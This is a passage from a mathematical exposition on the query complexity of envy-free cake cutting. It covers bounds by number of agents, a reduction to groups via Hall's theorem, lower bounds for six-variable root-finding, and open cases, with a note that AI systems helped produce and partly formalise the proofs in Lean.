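| 4 | log(1/ε) | log(1/ε) | log³(1/ε) |
| 5 | log²(1/ε) | log(1/ε) | log³(1/ε) |
| 6 | 1/ε | log(1/ε) | (1/ε)² |
| 7 or more | 1/ε | ε^(−1/3) | (1/ε)² |

Six is the only number of agents for which we do not know whether a polylogarithmic algorithm exists. Mackenzie and Suzuki also tried to settle this case with AI systems, without success. For seven or more agents with additive values, the true power of 1/ε is between 1/3 and 1, but its exact value is unknown.

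The AI systems that developed Mackenzie and Suzuki's proofs also wrote a formal version in the proof-checking language Lean. This version verifies the query bounds for four, five, and seven or more agents, and the circuit constructions behind the two hardness results. It does not include the randomised bound or the polynomial-time algorithm for five agents.

### Groups, and roots in six dimensions

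Hollender and colleagues asked whether an algorithm can find an r-near envy-free division among m ≥ 4 groups of given sizes, for agents with monotone preferences, using a number of queries polynomial in n and log(1/r). No such algorithm exists for m ≥ 7, even if every group has only one member. The densities in Mackenzie and Suzuki's hard valuations never exceed some constant u, which is also a Lipschitz constant, so an r-near envy-free division has envy of at most 4ur. If we set r = ε/(4u), such an algorithm would find an ε-envy-free division with polylogarithmically many queries, which is impossible.

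The same is true for seven groups of k agents each. Suppose an algorithm divides the cake among the groups when we replace each of the seven hard agents with k copies of herself. In a table of how many copies of each agent are at each piece, every row and column sums to k. By Hall's theorem, we can then match the seven agents to different pieces so that each agent gets a piece one of her copies accepted. An algorithm for the groups would therefore also work for seven individuals.

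This also gives a lower bound for root-finding. With seven pieces, the excess function f has six variables, and each evaluation of f takes at most 7 · 7² = 343 evaluation queries. Every 1/72-root of f gives an r-near envy-free division, and the Lipschitz constant of f is of order 1/r. An algorithm that finds a 1/72-root of every sum-switching, alternating-monotone function in six variables with Lipschitz constant L therefore needs at least the order of L^(1/3) function evaluations.

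The hard function in three variables showed that these two properties do not make root-finding easy, but that function need not come from a cake. The hard functions in six variables come from cakes with additive values and one agent per piece. Further questions about the agents' values help with four and five agents, but they can't help here because the lower bound includes them too.

For six groups, the question is open even with one agent in each. For four or five single-agent groups, the fast algorithms guarantee that envy is small in value, but a small ε does not imply a small r, so they do not fully answer the question in terms of distance. If the four or five groups are larger, the question is open in terms of value as well. For seven or more groups of unequal size, such as one pair and six single agents, the argument with copies does not apply, so the complexity for those sizes is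 also open.
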